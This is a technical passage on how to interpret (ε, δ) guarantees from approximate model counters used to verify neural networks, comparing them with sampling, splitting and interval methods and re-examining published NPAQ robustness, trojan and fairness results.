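This experiment could also avoid δ altogether by counting exactly. Its largest input set, the images with exactly five flipped pixels, has about 75 million members, so an ordinary computer can run a network of this size on all of them and count the misclassified ones.

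## How to read the error factor, and how it differs from a margin of error

The promise limits the reported count c in terms of the true count |R|. A reader has c and wants to know |R|, so it helps to turn the inequality around:

c / (1 + ε) ≤ |R| ≤ (1 + ε) · c.

This is the same statement, because if c is within a factor of 1 + ε of |R|, then |R| is within that factor of c. The range holds whenever the run succeeds, and at least a fraction 1 − δ of all possible runs do.

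### A range for the true count

Suppose a counter estimates 900 violating inputs at ε = 0.8. The true number is between 900 / 1.8 = 500 and 900 × 1.8 = 1,620, so the estimate is at most 80% too high or 44% too low. Reading ε = 0.8 as "plus or minus 80%" would wrongly extend the range down to 180. In the running example, the reported count is 1.12 trillion, so the true count is between about 620 billion and 2.01 trillion.

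A percentage error also depends on which count is the denominator. Zhang and colleagues compared NPAQ's estimates with exact counts and divided each error by the estimate. For one network, NPAQ's average was 875 and the exact average was 1,806, which they report as an error of 106.4%. Dividing by the exact average instead gives 52%. An estimate at the lower limit of the guarantee, 44% below the exact count, has an error of 80% on their scale.

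Dividing a count by a known number of inputs leaves the error factor unchanged, so a violation fraction is as accurate as the count used to compute it. If the denominator is also an estimate, the two factors multiply. With both counts at ε = 0.8, the fraction can be off by a factor of 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24, so a reported 2% could be anything from 0.6% to 6.5%. Adding counts doesn't increase the factor. If someone counts the images misread as each wrong digit separately, and each count is within a factor of 1.8, the total is also within a factor of 1.8.

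### A margin of error is a fixed distance

Estimates from random samples usually come with an additive error, called a margin of error in opinion polls. With a margin of 0.01, the true fraction is within 0.01 of the estimate, whatever the estimate is.

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a margin-of-error guarantee for the share of a network's internal states that lead to unwanted behavior. The method relies on a classifier, so its margin is the sum of the classifier's measured error rate, the uncertainty in that measurement and the sampling error of the final estimate. Error factors would be multiplied instead. The worked example allows 0.02 each for the measurement uncertainty and the sampling error, so the margin is at least 0.04.

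A margin of error can also apply to a pass/fail threshold. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a sampling tool that tests whether the fraction of inputs violating a property is at most a threshold θ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it returns yes if the fraction is at most θ and no if it is above θ + η. Between those values, either answer is allowed. With θ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, for example, a network that fails on 10.05% of inputs may pass or not.

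The table compares a margin of 0.01 with a factor of 1.8, assuming that the estimate happens to equal the true fraction.

| Estimated fraction | Range with a margin of 0.01 | Range with a factor of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0 to 0.011 | 0.00056 to 0.0018 |
| 2^−60 ≈ 8.7 × 10^−19 | 0 to 0.01 | 4.8 × 10^−19 to 1.6 × 10^−18 |

When half of all inputs are violations, the margin of error is much more informative than the error factor. The factor gives the narrower range once the fraction is below about 1.6%. In the running example, the true number of violating inputs is about 10^12, and the margin allows any number from zero to about 10^28. That establishes that fewer than about 1% of inputs are violations, which is enough if the requirement is 5%, but the range is too wide to distinguish this network from one with a thousand times as many violating inputs.

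Papers use the letter ε for different quantities, so a report that gives only "ε = 0.03" also needs to give the formula that defines it. In the 2026 work on recurrent networks, ε is an additive margin. Yang and colleagues use it for the error factor and also, when they define robustness, for the number of input bits that an attacker may flip. Zhang and colleagues use it for the counter's tolerance and for the largest acceptable share of misclassified images.

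### Count the rarer side

A margin of error for the share of inputs that are violations also applies to the share that are safe, but an error factor does not. For example, if 5% of inputs are violations, give or take one percentage point, then 95% are safe, with the same margin.

Suppose a counter with ε = 0.8 estimates the number of safe inputs at 95% of the total. The true share is at least 95 / 1.8 = 53%, and the upper limit of 171% is uninformative because a share can't exceed 100%. Violations could therefore make up between 0% and 47% of the inputs. If the counter estimates the violations instead and gets 5%, their true share is between 2.8% and 9%, so the safe share is between 91% and 97.2%. The same factor of 1.8 gives a much narrower range when the estimate is small.

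An analyst should count whichever is rarer, the safe inputs or the violating ones. In the running example, a successful count of the safe inputs could return any number from 0.56 × 2^100 to 1.8 × 2^100. That range would be practically the same if the network had no violating inputs.

When violations and safe inputs each make up about half of the total, counting both can narrow the range. An estimate of 50% violations means the true share of violations is between 28% and 90%, if the estimate is within its error factor. An estimate of 50% safe inputs likewise puts violations between 10% and 72%. If both estimates are within their error factors, the true share is in the overlap, between 28% and 72%. By the union bound, the probability that both are is at least 1 − 2δ.

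In their fairness experiment, Baluta and colleagues took pairs of census records that differ only in marital status, gender or race. They counted the pairs for which a network's income prediction stays the same, as well as those for which it rises and those for which it falls. They did this for four networks and three features, which gives 12 sets of results. They conclude that changing the sensitive feature changes the prediction for 19% of inputs.

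The 12 shares of unchanged predictions average 81.1%, which suggests that 18.9% of predictions changed. But at ε = 0.8, the true average could be anywhere from 45% to 100%, so the share of changed predictions could be anywhere from 0 to 55%. Counting the rises and falls measures the changes directly and gives a similar average, 19.3%, with a much narrower range. If all of those runs succeeded, the true average is between 10.7% and 34.7%.

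### Ratios and differences of two counts

Let a and b be the reported counts for two networks, both at the same ε, and let A and B be the true counts. If both runs succeed, the true ratio A / B is within a factor of (1 + ε)² of the reported ratio a / b. The error is largest when one count is too high and the other too low, each by a factor of 1 + ε.

The difference has no such factor. Its range is

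a / (1 + ε) − (1 + ε) · b ≤ A − B ≤ (1 + ε) · a − b / (1 + ε).

If two estimates at ε = 0.8 are 1,000,000 and 900,000 violating inputs, the estimated difference is 100,000. The true difference could be anywhere from about −1.06 million to 1.3 million, so we can't tell which true count is larger.

An engineer can measure a difference better with a formula that describes both networks at once. Baluta and colleagues define properties over a set of networks, and one of their examples counts the inputs on which two networks disagree. The same construction can count the violations that occur only in the first network and those that occur only in the second. Shared violations cancel out, so A − B equals the first count minus the second.

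Suppose the two networks share most of their violations, and the counter finds 110,000 inputs that only the first gets wrong and 10,000 that only the second gets wrong. If both runs succeeded, the same calculation now puts the true difference between about 43,000 and 192,000, so the first network has more violating inputs. These counts require a larger formula because it has to include both networks.

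### When the guarantee settles a ranking

The first network certainly has more violating inputs than the second if the lowest possible value of A is above the highest possible value of B. This requires a / (1 + ε) > (1 + ε) · b, which rearranges to

a / b > (1 + ε)².

To establish that two true counts differ, the reported counts must differ by a factor of more than 3.24 at ε = 0.8, or more than 1.21 at ε = 0.1. Both runs must also succeed, and at δ = 0.2 the probability of that is only guaranteed to be at least 60%. If one of the counts is exact, a factor above 1.8 is enough at ε = 0.8.

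With a smaller ratio, the guarantee alone isn't enough to determine which network is better, though one may still be. A planned comparison should also allow for estimation errors that can shrink the reported ratio. At ε = 0.8, two successful runs are certain to pass the test only if the true counts differ by more than a factor of 1.8⁴, about 10.5. At ε = 0.1, a true factor of 1.47 is enough.

### NPAQ's robustness results

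These are Baluta and colleagues' average numbers of misclassified images for four digit classifiers at ε = 0.8, by the number of flipped pixels:

| Network | Up to 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH1 | 561 | 26,631 | 685,415 | 16,765,457 |
| ARCH2 | 789 | 35,156 | 928,964 | 21,011,934 |
| ARCH3 | 518 | 24,015 | 638,530 | 18,096,758 |
| ARCH4 | 664 | 25,917 | 830,129 | 29,138,314 |
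| Highest ÷ lowest | 1.52 | 1.46 | 1.45 | 1.74 |

No two networks differ by as much as a factor of 3.24 in any column. For up to two flips, the averages are 561 for ARCH1 and 789 for ARCH2, which differ by a factor of 1.4. The true average could be as high as 1,010 for ARCH1 and as low as 438 for ARCH2, so ARCH1 could have the higher true average.

Even a ratio above 3.24 would not have been enough here. Each average combines up to 30 counts, and each count has up to a 20% chance of being out of range (δ = 0.2), so there is no guarantee that all of them are in range.

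Even at face value, these figures don't support Baluta and colleagues' conclusion that ARCH1 has fewer misclassified images than the other three networks for up to five flips. ARCH3 has the lowest average in the first three columns. They also describe ARCH4 as having the most, but it has the highest average only for five flips. In that column, 17 of ARCH4's 30 runs timed out and none of ARCH1's did. The two averages therefore cover different sets of images, which may explain some of the gap between them.

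The same limit applies to their test of adversarial training, a defense that retrains a network on altered images. They compared four original networks with 16 retrained versions and report that the original was more robust in 11 of the 16 cases. The largest gap is between 518 misclassified images for the original ARCH3 and 961 for one of its retrained versions. That is a factor of 1.86, which is too small for the guarantee to show which network is more robust in any of the 16 comparisons.

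Exact counts would settle them easily. With 5,051 images to check around each of the 30 originals, each network needs only about 150,000 runs.

### The trojan results

For the trojan experiment, Baluta and colleagues trained four networks to output an attacker's chosen digit whenever an image carries the trigger. They did this for five target digits and saved each network after 1, 10 and 30 passes through the training data, which made 60 saved versions. NPAQ finished 55 of them. For each of those, they compared the trigger's success rate on test images with NPAQ's estimate of its success rate over all possible images that carry it.

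These results hold up much better under a stricter reading. The rate on the test images has no counting error because it comes from running the network on them, so a factor of more than 1.8 between that rate and the estimated overall rate is enough to show a real difference. The two rates differ by more than that in 47 of the 55 finished versions. In the most extreme case, the rate is 77.70% on the test images and an estimated 0.19% overall, or at most 0.34% after allowing for the error factor. Each of the 47 differences, taken alone, is established with at least 80% confidence.

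A more specific claim from the same experiment has weaker support. Baluta and colleagues report that, for each network and target digit, the version with the highest estimated rate over all images also has the highest test rate in only 10 of 20 cases. But the highest estimate is more than 3.24 times each of the other two in only two of the 20. One is ARCH1 with target digit 9, where the estimates are 2.29%, 12.11% and 0.19%. With target digit 5, the top two estimates for the same network are 27.73% and 25.78%, so either version could have the highest true rate. The figure of 10 in 20 could therefore change with more precise counts.

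The decimals in these percentages can also make the estimates look more precise than they are. The highest estimate in the table, 70.31%, is 45/64. There are 2^96 possible images with the trigger, so the count was 45 × 2^90, from a cell with 45 solutions under 90 constraints. One more solution in that cell would have raised the estimate to 71.88%. The promise is only that the true rate lies between 39% and 100%.

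### The fairness results

The fairness experiment also tests whether changing a sensitive feature more often raises or lowers the predicted income. The table gives the estimated percentage of record pairs for which the prediction rises, then the percentage for which it falls.

| Change | ARCH1 | ARCH2 | ARCH3 | ARCH4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married to divorced | 0.00 / 10.78 | 4.09 / 20.07 | 4.37 / 21.93 | 3.81 / 13.75 |
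| Female to male | 9.13 / 2.07 | 18.69 / 6.58 | 9.34 / 12.11 | 5.84 / 10.19 |
| White to Black | 5.57 / 9.16 | 14.34 / 8.63 | 6.24 / 18.58 | 5.84 / 10.35 |

Five of the 12 comparisons pass the test. For all four networks, a change from married to divorced lowers the prediction more often than it raises it. Baluta and colleagues describe the effect on the prediction as going from low to high income, but their figures show the reverse. For ARCH1, a change from female to male raises the prediction 4.4 times as often as it lowers it. Each of these five orderings holds with a guaranteed confidence of at least 60%.

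The other seven fall short, including all four for race. Baluta and colleagues contrast ARCH1, which favors men, with ARCH4, which they describe as leaning toward women. The ARCH4 estimates of 10.19% and 5.84% differ by a factor of 1.74, so the guarantee supports the claim about ARCH1 but not the one about ARCH4.

The 0.00% for ARCH1 could be a nonzero count rounded down. In the same row, ARCH2's 4.09% corresponds to a count of about 9.9 × 10^16, which implies a total of about 2.4 × 10^18 pairs, so any count below about 120 trillion would appear as 0.00%. The rounding doesn't affect the order, but a reader who wants to know whether such cases exist needs the count itself.

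### How large the error is in practice

A prediction can only stay the same, rise or fall, so the three true percentages add up to 100%. The estimates for ARCH3 and race are 78.23%, 6.24% and 18.58%, which add up to 103.05%. Across the 12 sets of results, the totals of the estimates range from 98.40% to 103.05%.

These totals show that the estimates contain some counting error and suggest that it is much smaller than allowed. If every estimate were off by the maximum allowed in the same direction, a total could be as low as 56% or as high as 180%. The check is most sensitive to errors in the largest share, since an error of 40% in a share of 5% moves the total by only two percentage points. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel.

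Anyone who counts a complete set of exclusive outcomes can do this check without an exact counter. The check can also reveal a wrong denominator. If Baluta and colleagues had divided by a total that included invalid records, all 12 sums would have been well below 100%.

Lei and colleagues also found reassuringly small errors when they compared the counts from their version of ApproxMC with exact counts. The average error was 0.027 at ε = 0.8 and 0.014 at ε = 0.4. If NPAQ's errors were typically that small, most of the orderings in its tables with ratios of 1.4 or more would be correct. But this inference relies on how the counter performs on other formulas, so a report should keep it separate from what the guarantee establishes.

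Zhang and colleagues found larger errors when they ran NPAQ at its default settings on their own digit classifiers and compared 115 estimates with exact counts from BDD4BNN. Eighty-nine were within a factor of 1.8 of the exact count. Of the other 26, 19 were too high and seven too low. A failure rate of exactly 20% would produce 23 failures on average, so 26 could be consistent with the guarantee, though it is far more than the small errors in other tests would suggest.

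The two tools may not have counted the same thing. Zhang and colleagues count an image as misclassified if the network's answer differs from the true digit, and the network gets several of their original images wrong before any pixel changes. A tool that compared answers with the network's answer on the original image would get very different counts for those originals.

At least one of the exact averages also looks wrong. For network P9, Zhang and colleagues give an average of 3,968,609 misclassified images within four flips, or 97.08%. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that at most 3% of the images within four flips are misclassified for four of the ten originals. Even if every image around the other six were misclassified, the average could not exceed about 68%. The 26 mismatches are a reason to check NPAQ's counts against exact ones where possible, but they are not a reliable measure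 of how often the counter fails.

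## Why the error factor holds for tiny fractions, where sampling fails

In the running example, about one input in a billion billion is a violation, yet the counter still guarantees an estimate within a factor of 1.8. A tester would need to run the network on about 2 × 10^19 random inputs to get the same guarantee, because the error in sampling depends on how many violations turn up in the sample, and the tester can't control that number when violations are rare. The counter's error depends instead on the average number of violating inputs in a cell, which the counter can adjust by adding constraints.

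### The error depends only on the average cell

With m constraints, a cell has μ = |R| / 2^m violating inputs on average. To see how far a single cell's count can be from μ, we write the count, C, as a sum of indicators, one for each violating input. An indicator equals 1 if its input is in the cell, which has probability 2^−m, and 0 otherwise.

An indicator with average q has variance q(1 − q), which here is just under 2^−m. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus a covariance term for every pair, and a pair's covariance is zero if its two members are independent. Any two inputs land in the cell independently, so all of these terms vanish:

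Var(C) = |R| · 2^−m · (1 − 2^−m) ≤ μ.

Yang and Meel start their analysis from these two facts. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) uses the same indicators for projected solutions, so an encoding's helper variables do not change the analysis. It also notes that random XOR constraints keep or remove any three inputs independently, which is more than this argument needs.

Chebyshev's inequality turns a variance into a limit on large deviations:

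Pr[ |C − μ| ≥ t · μ ] ≤ Var(C) / (t · μ)² ≤ 1 / (t² · μ).

The estimate is C · 2^m and the true count is μ · 2^m, so t is also the relative error of the estimate. An estimate at the bottom of the guaranteed range is 44% too low, so t = 4/9. With μ = 64, the chance of an error that large in either direction is at most 0.079.

The right-hand side contains neither |R| nor the number of possible inputs, only the square root of μ. The standard deviation is at most 12.5% of the average when μ is 64 and at most 6.25% when μ is 256. The counter chooses m to keep μ in the tens.

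### What changes when violations are rarer

The table compares the running example with a network that has 2^90 violating inputs out of the same 2^100.

| | 2^40 violating inputs | 2^90 violating inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Violation fraction | 2^−60 | 2^−10, about 0.1% |
| Constraints | 34 | 84 |
| Average number of violating inputs in the cell | 64 | 64 |
| Inputs in the cell | 2^66 | 2^16 = 65,536 |
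| Bound on the chance of an error of 44% or more | 0.079 | 0.079 |

Violating inputs are as rare inside the cell as outside it, since 64 out of 2^66 is again 2^−60. The constraints only reduce how many there are to find. With 2^90 violating inputs, the cell would have 65,536 members, and a program could run the network on each. But the cell for 2^40 violating inputs has 2^66 members, and checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 2,300 years. The solver uses deduction to cover them all instead.

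A larger input space doesn't affect the error either. If the network had 1,000 input bits and still 2^40 violating inputs, the counter would again stop at about 34 constraints. Each constraint would involve about 500 bits instead of 50, which could make the solver much slower. Rarer violations may therefore take longer to count, with no loss of accuracy. In NPAQ's experiments, however, Baluta and colleagues report that the running time did not depend on the true count.

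### Shorter constraints can weaken the bound

SAT solvers slow down as XOR constraints get longer, so an obvious remedy is to include each input bit with a probability q well below 1/2. The danger is that similar inputs then tend to stay together. A constraint gives the same parity to two inputs that differ in d bits with probability

(1 + (1 − 2q)^d) / 2.

At q = 1/2, this probability is 1/2 for any two different inputs. At q = 0.05, a constraint on 100 input bits involves only five of them on average, and it keeps two inputs that differ in one bit together 95% of the time. The probability that they stay together through 34 constraints is 17%, compared with one in 17 billion at q = 1/2.

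The covariance terms are no longer zero. If violating inputs came in groups of 16 that always stayed together, the variance would be about 16 times as large, and the Chebyshev bound of 0.079 would rise above 1 and guarantee nothing. Violating inputs often resemble one another. In a robustness count, for example, they are all within k flips of one image, so no two differ in more than 2k pixels.

*Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting* (2015) proves that sparse constraints can make a counter unreliable if it only tests whether cells are empty. If the constraints are so short that, for some set of solutions, cells that should have 2^c solutions on average are empty at least half the time, then the counter is within a factor of 2^c of the true count with probability at most 1/2, whatever its settings.

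A counter can compensate for a loss of independence by listing more solutions per cell. *Probabilistic Model Counting with Short XORs* (2017) measures this loss with a "boost" factor B, which is 1 for pairwise independent constraints, and gives a guaranteed estimate in time proportional to B². At the loosest accuracy allowed, its algorithm lists up to 72 solutions per cell for B = 1 and up to 1,224 for B = 2.

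Meel and Akshay (2020), in *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting*, shortened the constraints while keeping the guarantee. They proved that the sets with the highest variance are those with the most pairs of similar solutions, and used known results on how many such pairs a set of a given size can have. This showed that later constraints can be shorter than earlier ones, with q for the i-th constraint shrinking roughly in proportion to (log i) / i. Their counter, ApproxMC5, was significantly faster than its predecessor on a benchmark of 1,893 formulas. According to Meel and Akshay, every earlier sparse design had given up the guarantee in its practical version. If a report mentions short or sparse XOR constraints, it is worth checking that a proof like theirs covers the ones used.

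### Most draws are much better than the bound, and a few are much worse

The variance bound μ is an average over all possible draws of the constraints. Suppose the network in the running example has a backdoor and fails only when 60 particular pixels have preset values. The other 40 pixels are free, which gives the 2^40 violating inputs. In about 63 of 64 draws, the 34 constraints are independent of one another on the free pixels and leave exactly 64 violating inputs whatever the targets are, so the estimate is exactly right.

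In the remaining draws, adding some of the constraints together cancels all the free pixels and leaves a condition on the trigger pixels alone. Every violating input has the same trigger pixel values, so this condition keeps all of them or none. The cell then usually has either 128 violating inputs or 0, each 64 away from the average. The variance is 64² in one draw out of 64 and zero in the rest, so it averages 64, which is exactly the bound. Such draws could spoil the median of nine rounds only if there were five or more of them, and the chance of that is below one in eight million.

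*Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions*, from November 2026, measured the same pattern on 277 outputs of benchmark circuits with 9 to 24 inputs, which are small enough to compute the variance of each draw exactly. The constraints left between 32 and 64 solutions per cell on average. For a typical draw, the standard deviation was only 1.3% of the true count, but the average variance corresponded to a standard deviation of 14.1%, about what pairwise independence predicts. The gap comes from the 4.2% of draws, which the paper calls catastrophic, where the standard deviation was above a quarter of the true count.

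Even so, a single estimate fell outside a factor of 1.8 of the true count in only 1.69% of runs. The median of three estimates did so in 0.03%, and the median of nine never did. When the test included ApproxMC's search for the number of constraints, one round missed in 1.04% of calls on average and in 5% for the worst circuit output, both below the proven limit of 36% for one round.

The paper also gives a formula for when bad draws are likely. If all solutions share f independent parity conditions, m random constraints on n input bits will include about 2^(m + f − n) of these conditions on average. For the 60-pixel trigger, this is 2^(34 + 60 − 100), or 1/64. With only four fixed pixels, it would be 2^−62, which is negligible. Small circuits with many solutions are much more likely to have this problem than a large network with rare and varied violations.

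A counter can avoid the bad draws by first finding the parities that all solutions share and then choosing constraints that don't contain them. The paper proves that this keeps the variance within the same bound. On the circuits, it reduced the share of single estimates that missed from 1.69% to 0.65%. On 63 larger formulas, where random constraints rarely hit a shared parity, it didn't improve accuracy (0.9% of single rounds missed, against 0.5% with ordinary constraints), but it made the constraints about a third shorter. For the network with the 60-pixel trigger, the constraints would involve only the 40 free pixels, and every draw would leave exactly 64 violating inputs.

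### What the same promise costs by sampling

In Monte Carlo sampling, let N be the number of random inputs, p the true violation fraction and p̂ the share of violations in the sample. Chernoff bounds limit how far p̂ can stray from p when the samples are independent. In the form that Baluta and colleagues use in their PROVERO paper, they are

Pr[ p̂ ≥ p + η ] ≤ e^(−Nη² / 3p) and Pr[ p̂ ≤ p − η ] ≤ e^(−Nη² / 2p).

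To match the counter at ε = 0.8, p̂ must be less than 80% too high and less than 44% too low. Substituting η = 0.8p in the first bound gives e^(−0.213·Np), and η = 4p/9 in the second gives e^(−0.099·Np). At Np = 18 the two add up to 0.19, just inside δ = 0.2. The tester therefore needs about

N = 18 / p

samples, enough to expect 18 violations.

For p = 0.15%, this is 12,000 runs of the network. For p = 2^−60, it is 2 × 10^19 runs, which would take about 660 years at a billion runs per second. Chernoff bounds are somewhat loose, and using exact probabilities reduces the requirement to about 6 / p, but a factor of three makes no practical difference at 2^−60.

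Both methods base each estimate on at most a few dozen violations, 18 in a sample or about 64 in a cell. A tester needs 1/p runs on average to find each violation, whereas the solver searches for violations directly, using the formula that describes the network.

### What zero hits show

If a fraction p of inputs are violations, the chance of finding none in a random sample of N inputs is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). This bound is about 0.05 when p = 3/N. A sample with no violations therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that the violation fraction is below about 3/N, a result known as the rule of three.

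If a million samples contain no violations, the tester can conclude that the violation fraction is below three in a million. For a network with 100 input bits, almost 4 × 10^24 inputs could still be violations. In the running example, the chance that a million samples include even one of the 1.1 trillion violating inputs is less than one in a trillion, so the tester would almost certainly get the same result from this network as from one that never fails. To lower the bound to 2^−60, the tester would need about 3.5 × 10^18 samples without a violation.

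A model count of 0, by contrast, is exact. Anyone who reports "no violations found" should state which method produced the result and, for sampling, how many inputs were tested.

### Telling zero from one

The allowed range is set by multiplying and dividing the true count by 1 + ε. At ε = 0.8, a successful run must therefore return 0 if the true count is 0, and a number between 0.56 and 1.8 if the true count is 1. Any method that meets this guarantee for every formula can also tell, with at least 80% probability, whether a formula has a solution. A method with a margin of error of 0.01 doesn't have to make this distinction, because an estimate of 0 is within 0.01 of both 0 and 2^−60.

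The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a formula has a solution. It is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some randomized polynomial-time program never answers yes wrongly and answers yes at least half the time when yes is correct.

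A polynomial-time counter with this guarantee would put satisfiability in RP. A program could set the variables one at a time, each time choosing a value for which the counter still returns a count above 0, and repeating the counter's runs enough to make errors unlikely. It would then check the complete assignment and answer yes only if it satisfied the formula. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so every problem in NP would then be in RP. Baluta and colleagues' conversion of formulas into BNNs extends the argument to networks. They conclude that no polynomial-time method, Monte Carlo included, can give this guarantee for all BNNs unless NP = RP.

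Nobody has proved that NP and RP are different, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP question. The argument doesn't establish how slow a solver must be or show that any particular network is hard. ApproxMC uses a SAT solver because its guarantee requires deciding satisfiability, which solvers often do well on formulas that people need to count.

A simpler limit, which needs no assumption about NP, applies to a tester who can only run the network and look at its outputs. Such a tester cannot distinguish a network with no violations from one with 2^40 violations scattered at random until they try one of the 2^40 violating inputs. N runs find one with probability at most N · 2^−60. The solver is not subject to this limit because it works from the network's weights.

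### Where sampling is enough

Sampling requires much less of the network. PROVERO only needs to draw independent inputs and run the network on them. It doesn't need access to the weights or a logical encoding, so it also works on large networks with ordinary decimal weights and on randomized networks. The tester can choose any input distribution, including photographs from the camera the network will use in service, whereas a count that weights all 2^100 inputs equally can't reflect that choice.

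Many requirements also set thresholds high enough for sampling to check. Suppose at most one input in 100,000 may be a violation. By the rule of three, 300,000 samples without a violation establish this at 95% confidence. A network whose true fraction of violations is one in ten million will pass that test about 97% of the time. A network whose true fraction is one in 200,000 also meets the requirement but will pass only 22% of the time, so the tester would need a larger sample and a rule that allows a few violations.

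PROVERO also needs many samples when the failure rate is close to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a margin of 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the straightforward Chernoff calculation requires more than 55 million samples. Baluta and colleagues estimate that this would take over 1,083 hours of GPU time for a large image classifier that needs 70.9 milliseconds per input. PROVERO reduces the number of samples by adjusting the parameters of its tests as it runs. A small sample can be enough to distinguish a network that fails on 0.1% of inputs from one that fails on 10%. PROVERO checked large networks for robustness within an hour.

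It can also search for the largest change to an image at which the share of misclassified versions stays below a chosen threshold. Baluta and colleagues call this size the adversarial hardness and found that it correlates strongly with the smallest change that established attacks need to fool the network. The two quantities still differ, because the sample could miss a single misclassified version within that distance.

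Sampling could also estimate most of the fractions in NPAQ's paper. A trojan success rate of 0.19% would take about 9,500 runs of a small network, and a misclassification rate of 11% would take fewer than 200. NPAQ had up to 24 hours for each formula. The paper objects that Monte Carlo methods lack sound guarantees. That is correct for a method that has to work on every formula, but at these fractions sampling can give the same ε and δ. The tester doesn't need to know p in advance, because they can keep sampling until they find a fixed number of violations. The likely exception is the fairness result printed as 0.00%. That fraction is below 0.005%, so sampling would need at least 360,000 runs and possibly far more.

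Counting has another advantage over sampling when valid inputs are hard to generate. Images within three flips of an original are easy to draw at random. But if a complicated formula defines the valid inputs, random bit patterns may almost never satisfy it, and finding one that does may take a solver.

### Reaching rare violations in steps

Multi-level splitting samples rare events without waiting for them to occur by chance. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied it to neural networks. The method needs a score that is at least zero when an input is a violation and below zero otherwise. For an image classifier, the score can be the network's highest output for any wrong label minus its output for the right one.

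The method draws a set of inputs, sets a level that a fixed share of them reach, say the top 10%, and discards the rest. It copies the survivors to restore the original number and changes each copy in small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it back below the level. It then sets a higher level and repeats the process until the level reaches zero. The estimate is the product of the shares that survived:

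p = P₁ · P₂ · … · P_K.

If 10% of the inputs survive each level, reaching a fraction of 2^−60 takes about 18 levels. At 20,000 inputs per level, that is roughly 360,000 inputs instead of 2 × 10^19, though each small step requires another run of the network.

Any violating input the method finds proves that a violation exists. The estimated fraction has no (ε, δ) guarantee, because it depends on how well the random steps explore the inputs above each level and on the score rising as inputs get closer to a violation. A backdoor with a 60-pixel trigger might not affect the score until every trigger pixel is in place, in which case the score could not guide the search toward it. If no violation exists, the levels would keep rising without ever reaching zero, so Webb and colleagues stop the search and return 0 once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum. A result of 0 therefore means that the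 fraction is probably below that minimum.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-made score with one learned from examples of failures and normal cases. On misclassified MNIST digits, its average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than the traditional method's. Assuming that the estimated share at each level is not too high on average, SCARCE guarantees with 95% confidence that its estimate is less than 20 times the true probability. The guarantee does not rule out an estimate that is far too low, which is the more dangerous error for a safety claim.

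Importance sampling instead draws from an altered distribution in which the rare event is common, then weights each sample to correct for the change. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) apply this to rare language model outputs in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, changing the model's weights until the output becomes frequent. For one family of events with probabilities between 10^−7 and 10^−9, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. On the smaller of their two models, for events rarer than 10^−7, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 16) of independent reference values. This accuracy isn't guaranteed for events they didn't test.

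### Intervals without a failure probability

Other methods use a verifier to divide the inputs into regions and return a range that is certain to contain the true probability. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this for inputs with Gaussian noise in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*. Their program cuts the input space into boxes, and the verifier CROWN tries to prove each box entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The probability that the network is safe is at least the total probability of the boxes proved safe, and at most 1 minus that of the boxes proved unsafe. The program keeps splitting the undecided box with the highest probability until the total probability of the undecided boxes falls below the width chosen for the range.

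The final range does not depend on chance, so there is no δ. But its width is an absolute margin of error. To tell a violation fraction of 2^−60 from zero, the program would have to decide all but about a billionth of a billionth of the total probability. It also starts from a bounded region that contains, for example, 99.999% of the probability, and the 0.001% outside that region would be enough to hide such a fraction.

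*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) decides whether a network meets its specification with at least a required probability. It splits on the state of individual neurons instead of dividing the input space, which works better when there are many inputs. Wang and Tsiotras prove that it reaches the right answer for networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative totals and leave positive ones unchanged. The probability of each branch is easy to calculate for Gaussian inputs, but for other distributions the program may have to estimate it by sampling, which brings back sampling error.

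An exact count is possible in the same way. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues use a verifier to check whether a region contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input. If it contains both, they split it in half and check each half the same way. If it contains only violations, they add its size to the count. In a small example with 10,201 possible inputs, this gives 8,951 violations, or 87.7%.

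The number of regions depends on how the violations are arranged, but the XOR counter's error bound does not. For the backdoor with a 60-pixel trigger, splitting on the trigger pixels first would produce only 61 regions, because each split leaves one half completely safe. If the same 2^40 violations were scattered at random, almost every one would need its own region.

For larger networks, Marzari and colleagues use CountingProVe, which repeatedly cuts the region in two, keeps one side at random and multiplies the final count by 2 for each cut. Every violation has a 50% chance of surviving a cut, so the result is right on average, just as with XOR constraints. But neighboring violations tend to survive together, so the variance is too large for Chebyshev's inequality to give a useful bound. Because the average is right, a result is still more than 2^β times too high with probability at most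 2^−β. CountingProVe divides each result by 2^β and reports the lowest of t independent runs, which exceeds the true violation rate with probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 1 and five runs, this is about 3%. The reported number is a lower bound, so it can show that a network has many violations but not that it has few.

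## Choosing ε and δ, and what they cost

A user sets ε and δ before the run, and lowering either one makes the run longer. A smaller ε raises the threshold, so the solver has to find more solutions in each cell, and a smaller δ raises the number of rounds. The running time is roughly proportional to the threshold times the number of rounds, so asking for more precision or confidence than a decision requires can waste days of computing.

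### Setting ε from the gap

Suppose a requirement allows at most L violating inputs. If the run succeeds, a reported count c proves that the network meets the requirement when (1 + ε) · c ≤ L. But c may itself be too high by a factor of 1 + ε. A successful run is therefore certain to pass the network only if

(1 + ε)² · |R| ≤ L, or equivalently ε ≤ √(L / |R|) − 1.

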